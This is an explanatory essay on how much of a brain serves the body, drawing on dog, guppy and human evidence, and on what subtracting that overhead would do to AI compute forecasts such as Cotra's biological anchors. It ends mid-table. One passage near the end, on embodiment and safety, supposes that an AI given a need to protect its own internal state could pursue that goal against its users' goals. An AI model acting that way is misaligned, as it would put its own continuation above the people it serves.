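Dogs vary much more in body size than people do. In a citizen-science project, owners tested more than 7,000 purebred dogs from 74 breeds at home. In the memory test, the owner hid a treat under one of two cups while the dog watched, then made it wait before choosing. In the self-control test, the owner forbade the dog to take a treat and recorded how long it waited. Breeds with larger estimated brains did better on both tests. But according to the University of Arizona's *Do Bigger Brains Equal Smarter Dogs?*, brain size did not predict how well dogs followed a pointing finger, the researchers' measure of social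 intelligence.

In Horschler and MacLean (2019), *Leveraging brain–body scaling relationships for comparative studies*, the lightest dog breed weighs 3.4 kilograms and has an estimated brain of 55 grams, or 1.6% of its body weight. The heaviest weighs 59.8 kilograms and has an estimated brain of 122 grams, or 0.2%. Jerison's formula gives the small breed an EQ of 2.0 and the large one 0.66. The smallest dogs tended to perform worse than larger ones, although they should have performed much better if brain mass beyond the body's expected requirement produced cognition.

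The study's weakness is that the researchers calculated each breed's brain weight from its body weight, using measurements of other dogs. The biologist Stephen Montgomery objected that the calculated brain weights contain no information beyond the body weights. Horschler and MacLean agree that their data can't separate the effects of brain weight and body weight. They defend their method with 148,500 simulated regressions, which show that body weight is a good enough substitute for brain weight when sizes vary as widely as they do in dogs. But the simulations assume that performance depends on brain weight, so they show only that the method would detect such an effect. Some other feature of large dogs could still have produced the result.

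Even so, the data put a rough limit on how much brain a large body needs. The heaviest breed has 17.6 times the body mass of the lightest and 2.2 times the brain mass, so brain mass rises across breeds as body mass to the power 0.28. Dividing brain mass by body mass to the power 0.28 would therefore give every breed about the same adjusted brain size, and a higher exponent would put small dogs ahead. If brain size is the reason large dogs did better, the right exponent for these two skills is below 0.28. That is far below the 0.67 that EQ assumes and roughly in line with the 0.27 from comparing male and female primates.

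The correlation between breeds' average estimated brain weight and average performance was about 0.54. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual dogs, so the figure doesn't mean that brain size matters more in dogs than in people. The traits breeders selected for may also matter. *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* found no breed differences in short-term memory among 822 dogs. It did find differences in self-control, but the best breeds included Border Collies and Australian Shepherds, medium-sized herding dogs that have to hold back from attacking the animals they herd.

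### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for larger and smaller brains, whereas in people and dogs researchers can only observe the brain sizes that exist. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They then kept the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body length and, separately, those of the 20% with the smallest. They ran the experiment in three separate populations, which makes it unlikely that chance differences between families explain the results. According to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, relative brain size differed by 13.6% between the large-brained and small-brained fish in the fourth generation.

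The team tested the females' learning after only two generations of selection. During training, a fish saw a card with two symbols at one end of its tank and a card with four at the other, and always found food beside the same number. The team then removed the food and recorded which card the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. They also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, and researchers later found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. These disadvantages support the view that brains can stay small in nature even when larger ones would improve learning.

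The biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether the test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish may have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) replies that the fish ate every day and got no other food. Healy and Rowe also asked whether large-brained fish might simply prefer four symbols. In a separate group without training, preferences did not differ significantly between large-brained and small-brained fish (p = 0.19), whereas performance after training did (p = 0.006).

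The reply about feeding is convincing on whether the small-brained fish ate at all, but the evidence that they were as keen to eat as the large-brained fish comes from only 24 fish, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Later tests make motivation a less likely explanation. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, male guppies had to find their way to a female instead of food, and large-brained males again did better. The advantage is less consistent outside these learning tests. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports a survival benefit only in females.

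In the most detailed follow-up, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 female fish to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. The large-brained lines by then had 15.4% larger brains and 11.9% more neurons. Both groups learned the original colour equally well, and the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster after a switch. But neither group learned the general rule that the colours would keep switching, which some other species do learn.

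Boussard and colleagues also report better long-term memory in the large-brained fish, but the evidence is indirect. These fish made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, presumably because they remembered the old colour better. Fish that were just slower to abandon a habit would make the same mistakes. The large-brained fish relearned faster, which counts against that explanation, but the test wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. Most of the guppy results also come from one set of breeding lines, so they aren't fully independent, though Boussard and colleagues cite a similar advantage in mice bred for large brains.

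The guppies also bear on whether running the body takes up a large, fixed part of the brain, because the larger-brained fish did not have larger bodies. If nine-tenths of a guppy's brain ran its body and a brain 15% larger used all the extra tissue for thinking, the fish would have 2.5 times as much tissue for thinking. An advantage that large should be obvious in almost any test, but the actual advantages were modest. However, Kotrschal and colleagues note that the brain's regions have the same relative sizes in both kinds of fish, so the region that processes vision grew along with the rest. Selection seems to have enlarged the whole brain, in which case the tissue for thinking grew by only about 15%, whatever its share of the brain.

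The human slope has a similar ambiguity. If people with larger brains have proportionally more of every region, 8% more brain means 8% more tissue for thinking. If half the brain runs the body and that half stays the same size, 8% more brain means 16% more tissue for thinking, so the same 4 IQ points correspond to twice as large an increase. With a large fixed overhead like this, applying the raw human slope to an AI without a body would overestimate how much the AI gains from extra compute.

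### Blindness and a missing cerebellum

A large part of the human cortex normally processes vision, so if a brain can use spare sensory tissue for thinking, people blind from birth should think better. A commenter on *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* reasoned that the effect should be huge if intelligence depended only on how little sensory data the brain had to handle.

In people blind from birth, the brain regions that normally process vision respond to touch, sound and speech. After a quick search, the commenter found reports that blind people have better working memory and are better at telling sound frequencies apart, but none that they have higher IQs. The post's author thought the visual regions mostly switch to processing other senses and leave higher-level ability unchanged.

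The improvements in hearing and memory may come from practice rather than from the freed tissue. As the author noted, blind people have to memorize more of their surroundings. Blindness also deprives a child of information to learn from, which might cancel out a gain from having more tissue available. And a blind person still has to navigate the same three-dimensional world, with less data. The absence of a large rise in IQ therefore counts against the simple version of the sensory-input theory, but vision may still use some capacity that thinking could have used.

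People born without a cerebellum show the effects of missing brain tissue, rather than idle tissue. The cerebellum normally holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and a few people have reached adulthood with almost none of it. They typically learned to walk and talk late, their movements and speech remain clumsy, and many have some intellectual impairment. One commenter on the post emphasized that they don't completely lose any kind of movement but have a wide range of mental deficits.

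The mental deficits fit the other evidence that the cerebellum contributes to cognition, so counting all its neurons as body overhead would be wrong. But someone with a fifth of the usual number of neurons who can still hold a conversation has clearly lost less than four-fifths of their ability to think. This agrees with the energy data, in which a cerebellar neuron uses far less energy than a cortical one. However, there are very few such cases, and some of these people have other brain abnormalities that could cause the deficits. Their brains also developed without a cerebellum, so other regions may have taken over part of its work.

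Both tests depend on how freely a developing brain can reassign tissue. The commenter who raised blindness also objected that a blind person's brain still follows a plan that evolved for sight, and may not be plastic enough to match the brain of a species that had evolved without eyes. Losing signals from the eyes doesn't move the visual cortex from the back of the head or give it the connections of the regions used for planning. Evolution could change the plan over many generations. An engineer can decide before training that a model will have no visual input, and training can then use all the model's parameters for text. An AI might gain more from leaving out a sense than a blind person does.

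## How much of a brain serves the body

How much compute an AI could save by not having a body depends on how much of a brain serves the body. Estimates for humans range from under 1% of the brain to more than half, mainly because researchers disagree about which tissue to count.

### Expected mass and extra neurons

The quickest estimate treats Jerison's expected brain mass as the overhead, which comes to about 14% of a person's brain and 75% of an elephant's. Herculano-Houzel (2013), in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, follows Jerison in calling the rest "excess brain mass".

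Jerison also expressed the surplus as a number of cells, which he called "extra neurons". Using an amount instead of a ratio corrects one of the quotient's worst errors. By his formula, the capuchin in the earlier example has a surplus of about 45 grams and the gorilla about 208. Larger primates have only slightly fewer neurons per gram, so the gorilla also has several times as many extra neurons. This matches the gorilla's better test results, even though the capuchin has the higher quotient.

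Modern neuron counts extend the comparison beyond primates. If the body's share of neurons equals its share of brain mass, people have about 74 billion neurons beyond those that serve the body, elephants 64 billion and chimpanzees 16 billion, which would make elephants nearly our equals. Counting only the cortex gives 14 billion for people, about 4 billion for chimpanzees and 1.4 billion for elephants. This ranking is much more plausible, but raw cortical counts give the same one without subtracting the body's share.

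Some evidence suggests that bodies create work for brains. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites a study of 19 rodent species in which brain size correlated more closely with fat-free body weight than with the weight of fat. Fat has few nerves, so we should expect this if brain tissue serves muscle and skin. But we should also expect it if the same growth processes enlarge muscles, organs and brains together, since fat depends more on diet.

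### The neurons nearest the body

A more direct approach is to count neurons in the parts of the brain most closely connected to the body. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas do this for the brainstem and the other structures between it and the cortex. In primates, the number of neurons there rises in proportion to the number in the spinal cord, which relays signals to and from most of the body.

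People have about 700 million neurons in these structures, less than 1% of the brain's total, and about 24 cortical neurons for each of those neurons. The ratio is about 2 in rodents and in the mouse lemur, a tiny primate, and 20 in the squirrel monkey. It reaches 27 in the bonnet macaque, so ranking species' intelligence by this ratio would put that monkey above people.

The figure of under 1% is certainly too low, because parts of the cortex and cerebellum also sense and move the body. How neuron counts change with body size is more informative. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that in mammals other than primates, the number of neurons in these lower structures, which are nearest the body, grows as body mass to the power 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the cortex and 0.56 for the cerebellum. A mammal ten times as heavy therefore has about 2 times as many neurons in the lower structures,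 2.9 times as many in the cortex and 3.6 times as many in the cerebellum.

If larger bodies take up a growing share of the brain, the extra work must fall on the cortex and cerebellum, which is possible. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calculates that body mass explains 78–82% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and disputes the view that it is a poor guide to them. But this correlation, like the one between brain mass and body mass, doesn't show what the additional neurons do.

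### Where perception ends

Adding up the sensory and motor regions of the cortex gives a much larger human overhead. Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022), in *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, looked for areas arranged as maps, in which neighbouring points respond to neighbouring pitches, body parts or places in the visual field. They scanned volunteers who watched a rotating wedge, listened to vocal sounds that swept up and down in pitch, and moved one body part after another from face to foot. They found 117 such areas in each hemisphere, together covering 47% of the neocortex. Of these areas, 57 are visual, 34 auditory, 20 somatosensory (touch and the sense of body position) and 6 motor.

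The cortex and its wiring make up about 82% of human brain mass. If that mass is spread in proportion to surface area, the mapped areas account for about 39% of the brain. Counting the remaining 18% as serving the body too would raise the total to 57%.

However, many of the mapped areas do work that most people would call thinking. They include a region that responds to faces, parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with planning and working memory, and part of area 45, which is in a classic language region. Sereno and colleagues criticise the intuition that a region containing a map can't support higher cognition. A map shows how a region arranges its information, and a region arranged by position in the visual field could still be used to plan what to do next. The team's scans could also have missed some maps, since some complete maps in owl monkeys are narrower than the smallest volume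 a standard scanner can distinguish.

For macaques, *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* attributes 54% of the neocortex to vision, 11% to touch and body position, and 3% to hearing, for a total of 68%. People seem to devote less of their cortex to the senses, at 47%. *Evolution of the human brain* likewise reports that association areas, which combine information from several sources, take up a larger proportion of the cortical surface in humans. The gap between 68% and 47% is only approximate because the studies behind the two figures drew the boundary of sensory cortex differently.

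Some researchers reject any boundary between the parts of the brain that serve the body and those that serve cognition. The 2013 review of bird and mammal brains cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's objection that the brain is unlikely to have such separate parts. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* treats cognition and the control of movement as continuous, since skilled use of the hands may require planning a sequence of actions. If this view is right, no single percentage for the body's share of the brain is correct for every purpose. A forecaster can more usefully ask which of the brain's jobs a particular AI won't have to do.

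### What the cerebellum does

Counting the whole cerebellum as serving the body would raise the overhead to about 80% of neurons, before adding any of the cortex. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* describes how the view that the cerebellum only coordinates movement changed in the 1990s, when researchers traced connections in monkeys using viruses that spread from neuron to neuron. They found a pathway between the cerebellum and a part of the prefrontal cortex that doesn't control movement.

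Brain scans and studies of injuries have since shown roughly how work is divided within the cerebellum. According to *The cognitive cerebellum* (2026), the motor regions lie in the anterior lobe and a smaller area of the posterior lobe. Damage there causes clumsy movement and slurred speech. Much of the rest of the posterior lobe contributes to cognition and emotion. *The detailed organization of the human cerebellum* finds zones there whose activity rises and falls with that of cortical networks for memory, language and understanding other people. These zones could be large, because the human cerebellum is so tightly folded that it has almost 80% of the neocortex's surface area (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020, *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*).

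One theory holds that the cerebellum performs the same operation on thoughts as on movements, learning to predict what will happen next and correcting errors automatically. That would explain why its circuits look uniform. But the cerebellum's activity may correlate with thinking without thinking depending on it, and *New roles for the cerebellum in health and disease* acknowledges "valid arguments" against a role beyond movement. For instance, an animal may fail a test of learning only because it moves badly.

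The dispute matters less for compute than neuron counts suggest. Cerebellar neurons use so little energy that the cerebellum accounts for only 18–30% of the energy it and the cortex use together. If energy use is a fair guide to computation, even a purely motor cerebellum would account for less than a third of their combined computing capacity.

### How little control a body can need

Work on robots suggests that moving a body can take very little computation, because physical forces produce some of the movement. Engineers have built mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no controller. Gravity swings each leg forward, much as it does in a person. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) works out how large a controller has to be, given a body's physical limits.

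Their controller is a small neural network that receives the positions of the joints and chooses the next movements. A joint can't jump from one end of its range to the other in an instant, and many different commands produce the same motion. The controller therefore doesn't need a separate response for every imaginable combination of sensor readings. They proved that the following number of hidden units (the network's internal neurons) is enough:

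hidden units = sensor states that occur + independent ways to change the behaviour − 1

They tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint sensor had 16 possible readings, which allows 16^12, or about 280 trillion, combinations. While the robot walked, 63 combinations covered 80% of the recorded data, and there were 3 independent ways to change the behaviour. The formula therefore gives 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. They then trained 100 networks at each size from 1 to 100 hidden units. The best networks came close to the target walking speed with around 65 hidden units.

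The Santa Fe Institute, where Ay is a professor, contrasts these 65 neurons with 10^14 for an approach that ignores the body's mechanics. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the larger figure is for a controller that could respond in any way to any combination of sensor readings, and nobody would build one to make a robot walk. The paper's own formula for such a controller gives an even larger minimum, around 10^27. The walk was also easy, since the researchers generated the target gait by sending each joint a repeating wave, with no feedback from the sensors.

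The robot didn't have to see, choose a route or recover from a stumble, so 65 neurons isn't an estimate of what an animal needs. Montúfar and colleagues also caution that their theory doesn't yet apply directly to biological systems and that their networks are unrealistic models of brains. But the result weakens one argument for a large overhead. The difficulty of controlling a body depends on how many distinct situations the controller must handle and how many distinct things it must be able to do, so a body with more muscle isn't necessarily harder to control.

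### The cost of a fast response

Animals may still need large brains for control, partly because they must respond fast. Suppose choosing a movement takes a billion operations. An animal that has ten seconds to choose needs a brain that performs 100 million operations per second, but an animal that must react within a tenth of a second needs 10 billion per second. Neurons are slow, so a brain can only go faster by having many more of them work in parallel. The jumping spider *Portia* makes the opposite trade-off, planning elaborate detours towards its prey with a tiny brain, but slowly.

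Large bodies make the problem worse. At 50 metres per second, a signal from an elephant's foot takes 60 milliseconds to travel along 3 metres of nerve to the brain. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* cites the proposal that larger animals compensate by devoting more of the brain to predicting the results of their movements. A commenter on *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* suggested that the cerebellum exists to make up for the slowness of other regions, and that an unusually slow elephant brain might need an unusually good cerebellum. The number of cerebellar neurons rises rapidly with body mass, which is consistent with this. But no one has measured how much of an elephant's brain compensates for delays, and the trunk explains its cerebellum equally well.

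If the suggestion is right, part of a brain's capacity is there to meet deadlines that many AI systems don't have. A language model can take a minute over an answer, and a simulated robot can learn in a world that pauses while it computes. An AI without those deadlines could run at a lower rate of computation, measured in FLOP per second, but it wouldn't necessarily need fewer operations in total to solve a problem.

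### What removing the body does to returns

A simple model shows how overhead affects the returns to additional capacity. It is an original simplification, not a published result. Let A be ability, C the total capacity of a brain or AI (not ability, as in the earlier model), and B a fixed amount of capacity that serves the body:

A = k·(C − B)^α

The exponent α is the strength of the response to capacity available for thought. If α is 0.5, doubling that capacity multiplies ability by about 1.4. A small addition dC increases the available capacity by the proportion dC/(C − B), and ability rises by α times that proportion. Dividing by dC/C, the proportional increase in total capacity, gives the return:

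proportional return = α·C/(C − B)

With no overhead, the return is α. The table applies the formula to the estimates above. Its last column also gives the factor by which removing the overhead would reduce the capacity needed for the same ability.

| Basis for the overhead | Share of the brain | Return | Saving in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body | 0% | α | none |
| Person, Jerison's expected mass | 14% | 1.17α | 1.17 times |
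| Person, mapped cortex | 39% | 1.6α | 1.6 times |
| Person, mapped cortex and everything outside the cortex | 57% | 2.3α | 2.3 times |
| Elephant, Jerison's expected mass | 75% | 4α | 4 times |

Removing a fixed overhead therefore gives an AI more ability at any given size, but the AI gains proportionally less from growing. If α is 0.5, a 10% increase in capacity raises ability by 18% for the elephant, 5.7% for the person (using the 14% share) and 4.9% for an AI with no overhead.

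An AI without a body therefore gets more ability per unit of compute on average, but not necessarily from the next unit. When α is below 1, the next unit adds less ability, even in absolute terms, than it would to a brain that also serves a body, because the AI already has more capacity for thought and returns are diminishing. The next unit adds more only if α is above 1.

The slope changes differently if the overhead grows along with the brain. Suppose that B grows as C to the power ε, and let s be the share of capacity that serves the body. The return becomes:

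proportional return = α·(1 − s·ε)/(1 − s)

If the overhead is fixed, ε is 0, which gives the earlier result. If the overhead is a constant share of the brain, ε is 1 and the return is α, the same as without a body. An AI has a steeper slope than animals do only if ε is above 1.

The available figures mostly put ε below 1. In mammals other than primates, the number of neurons in the lower structures grows only as the number of cortical neurons to the power 0.66 (0.30/0.46, before rounding). Comparing macaques with people gives a similar answer. The human cortex has about 9 times as many neurons as the macaque's. If neurons are spread evenly, and sensory and motor areas take up 68% of the macaque cortex and 47% of the human cortex, then sensory and motor cortex grew about 6.5-fold and the rest about 16-fold, so ε is roughly 0.8. This estimate is rough because neurons are not spread evenly.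 Primary visual cortex alone holds about a third of a monkey's cortical neurons, which is more than its share of the area.

Some evidence from vision points the other way. The 2013 review describes a finding that, across primate species, the number of neurons in the primary visual cortex increases faster than the number in the relay station that feeds it. Larger eyes resolve finer detail, and the cortex needs disproportionately more neurons to preserve it. This could make the body's share of the brain grow as animals get larger. But the finding compares the visual cortex with its input, not with the rest of the brain, so it doesn't show that vision takes up a growing share of the brain.

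The elephant's return of 4α is also doubtful, because Jerison's expected mass is an average, not a minimum. Treating it as overhead would leave a mammal with a quotient of 1 with no ability in this model. The real overhead must be well below the expected mass, so for elephants both the saving and the change in slope are smaller than in the table.

### What a body might add

In the model, a body only uses up capacity. Some neuroscientists argue that a body also adds ability, because it supplies data to learn from, goals to pursue and experiences that give words their meaning. If so, removing the body could reduce k or α as well as B, and an AI might get less from its compute than a brain does.

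In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues distinguish external embodiment (acting on the world) from internal embodiment (sensing and regulating states such as hunger and temperature). In their example, a dinner guest asks, "Where is the salt?", and the listener understands this as a request, works out where the salt is relative to their own body and plans how to pass it. They argue that such understanding grows out of bodily experience, and that AI models need something like internal states to generalise as people do and to care about others.

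Their main evidence is that models fail at some tasks people find effortless. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human figure, and even newborns respond to the pattern. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Later versions recognised an upright figure, but all three models in the comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when it was rotated by 20 degrees. Models also scored poorly on tests of spatial reasoning and of acting in simulated environments.

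These failures are weak evidence that a body is necessary. Gemini improved at recognising the upright figure without gaining a body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and design to remove many of the remaining weaknesses. The models they tested date from October 2025 or earlier. A model might also fail because its training data contained few such displays.

They cite evidence that comes closer to measuring a benefit. A version of Gemini built for robotics completed twice as many robot tasks as the ordinary Gemini 2.0 when neither had practiced those tasks. That gain is large, but it is in physical tasks, and the argument about returns depends on a gain in general reasoning. In another study, simulated agents helped one another only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other. This result concerns an AI's goals rather than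 its capabilities.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is a better example of how acting can add ability. It had no body, but it learned from its own games and surpassed systems that learned from human play. Its success suggests that the benefit comes from feedback from one's own actions, which software can also get by playing games or running programs.

The argument that language is grounded in the body relies mostly on measurements of brain activity. Words such as "grasp" and "run" activate some of the circuits that people use to perform those actions. This shows that human brains connect language with movement, but not that understanding requires the connection. A system that learned from text could represent the same meaning in another way.

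The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay by neuroscientists who build virtual animals, argues that AI designers should copy the brain's constant feedback, its division into modules and its reliance on the body's mechanics. One of its examples is a dead trout that surges upstream because eddies behind a rock bend its body the way swimming does. The trout is good evidence that a body can make movement easier to control. It doesn't suggest that having a body makes an animal better at anything else, and the essay includes no measurements of an AI that improved by following its advice.

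In an interview for *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi also makes a safety argument. She says that current systems "have no built-in costs or disincentives", whereas the need to survive restrains animals. Developers do penalise unwanted outputs during training, so the contrast is less sharp than she suggests. And an AI that needed to protect its own internal state would have a new goal, which might conflict with its users' goals.

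A direct test would be to train two models with equal compute, give only one of them experience of acting in a physical or simulated world, and compare them on tasks that involve no movement. If the model with that experience reasoned better, some of what is counted as bodily overhead would really help with thinking. None of the experiments that Kadambi and colleagues describe makes this comparison.

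## The human brain as a yardstick for AI compute

A forecaster who knows what share of the brain an AI could skip still needs an estimate of how much the whole brain computes. The best-known figures come from two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world.

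### Matching the brain's performance

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that the brain can, given the right software. That amount could be much higher than the minimum needed, because the brain may not perform these tasks in the most efficient way. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating a sufficient amount.

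The method he relies on most adds up the signals that pass between neurons:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per signal would be enough if a synapse only multiplied the incoming signal by its strength. The upper figure allows for more complicated processes in the receiving neuron.

Another method takes the compute needed to approximate what a piece of neural tissue does, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. Both tissues process vision, so the method also assumes that the parts of the brain used for thinking compute about as intensively as the parts used for seeing.

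Physics limits how much compute the brain can do. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the most FLOP the brain can do per second. Carlsmith only sketches the remaining method, which uses how much information the brain can move around.

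He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. These are judgments based on limited knowledge. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. The experts also disagreed about where to start, with some taking simple models of neurons as the default and wanting evidence before adding detail, and others taking the full biology as the default and wanting evidence before leaving anything out.

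### From brain to training run

Carlsmith's figure is for running compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated training compute. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defines as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her main formula, slightly simplified, is:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplied it by ten because she judged that the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain, which makes F about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

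D is the number of data points the model must learn from, which depends on its number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and human reading speeds and reaction times suggest 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. She assumed, from experience with existing models, that the data required grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8.

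H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but it might take years when a model learns to run a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to 32 years).

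For short horizons the median H is 32 seconds, and her median training requirement works out to about 3 × 10^13 data points:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

The median horizon is about a thousand times longer in each successive range, so the requirement rises by roughly that factor each time. Cotra gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium horizons and 10^38 for long ones. (A summary by the research group Epoch AI lists 10^37 for long horizons, which is closer to a thousandfold step.)

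### Lifetimes, genomes and evolution

Cotra also considered three anchors that don't use a brain-sized network trained in the usual way. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach full productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold because AI systems need far more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used and discounted those they could easily have bought, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

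The genome anchor assumes a model that takes as much compute to run as the human brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, it would cost about $2 million to train a model the size of a mouse brain that could learn new video games as people do, and nobody had produced one.

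The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. A population of about 10^21 worms, at 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, performs about 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
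| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. All these figures assume 2020 algorithms, so the requirement falls as algorithms improve.

### Why the dates came out late

To turn compute requirements into dates, Cotra forecast how fast the supply of compute would grow. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would eventually double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result, as Scott Alexander reported in his review *Biological Anchors*, was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052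 and almost 80% by 2100.

In February 2026 Alexander published a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which calls the 2050s date no longer plausible. It draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumed growth rates with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had in effect assumed that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. Developers used 3.6 times as much computing power each year, and their algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. (The two figures of 3.6 match only by coincidence.)

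Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed was about 1.3-fold a year. Changing only that figure to 3.0 would have made her overall growth rate about 8.3-fold a year. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly reduce the compute needed to train a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

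Crox also put the observed rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research. The median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander thinks this suggests the framework was sound apart from one or two inputs. But he compares the new date with current opinion, not with an outcome, so the comparison doesn't yet confirm that the anchors were correctly placed.

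### Subtracting the body

Cotra's estimate for the brain covers the whole organ, including whatever part of it runs the body. As in the level effect worked out earlier, leaving out a share s cuts the running compute by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The time saved is how long growth in effective compute takes to deliver the same factor:

years saved = log(1/(1 − s)) / log(10.7)

In Cotra's formula, a smaller model takes less compute to run and also needs less training data, so training compute falls by a larger factor than running compute. She notes that a tenfold change in running compute changes training compute about a hundredfold, though the exact factor with her exponent of 0.8 is 63. The last column of the table uses the simpler rule that training compute grows with the square of model size.

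| Share of the brain serving the body | Reduction in running compute | Time saved, running compute only | Time saved, with the square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.17 times | 24 days | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 10 times | about 1 year | about 2 years |

The estimates for people in the previous section reached 57% at most, so the 90% row is an extreme case. Even avoiding a 90% overhead saves at most two years, while correcting the growth rates moved Davidson's date by 13 years. The savings would have been larger at the slower growth Cotra expected, 3.6-fold a year, where avoiding a 90% overhead would have saved 1.8 years, or 3.6 years with the square rule.

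The correction affects the anchors differently. The brain's running compute enters the lifetime and genome anchors only once, so a 90% overhead lowers them tenfold. The evolution anchor doesn't change, because it is based on worms rather than human brains. For the genome anchor, Cotra suggests a different correction, counting only the fraction of the genome that shapes the relevant features of the brain. That fraction could be small, but nobody has used it to revise the anchor.

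Whether to subtract the overhead depends on how the rest of the estimate was made. Subtraction makes sense for a figure built up from synapses, such as Carlsmith's, if the AI has no sensory or motor work to do. It would be a mistake for a figure based on comparing whole animals with AI models of similar ability. The animals were also running their bodies, so the comparison already includes the AI's benefit from having no body, and subtracting the overhead would count that benefit twice. Cotra's tenfold upward adjustment for less efficient designs is a judgment about how AI compares with the brain, so it could involve some of this double counting.

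Where subtraction is justified, it changes only the level of the compute estimate, so it doesn't narrow the effective FLOP gap. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) defines this gap as the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

### Ability and lifetime compute

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a simpler yardstick. He argued that the ability of a successful brain or AI system follows its training compute. For a brain, he counted the compute used up to maturity. The table gives some of his estimates, each alongside an AI system that used a similar amount of compute.

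| Brain or brain region | Lifetime operations | AI system | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | AlexNet, which classifies images | 5 × 10^17 |
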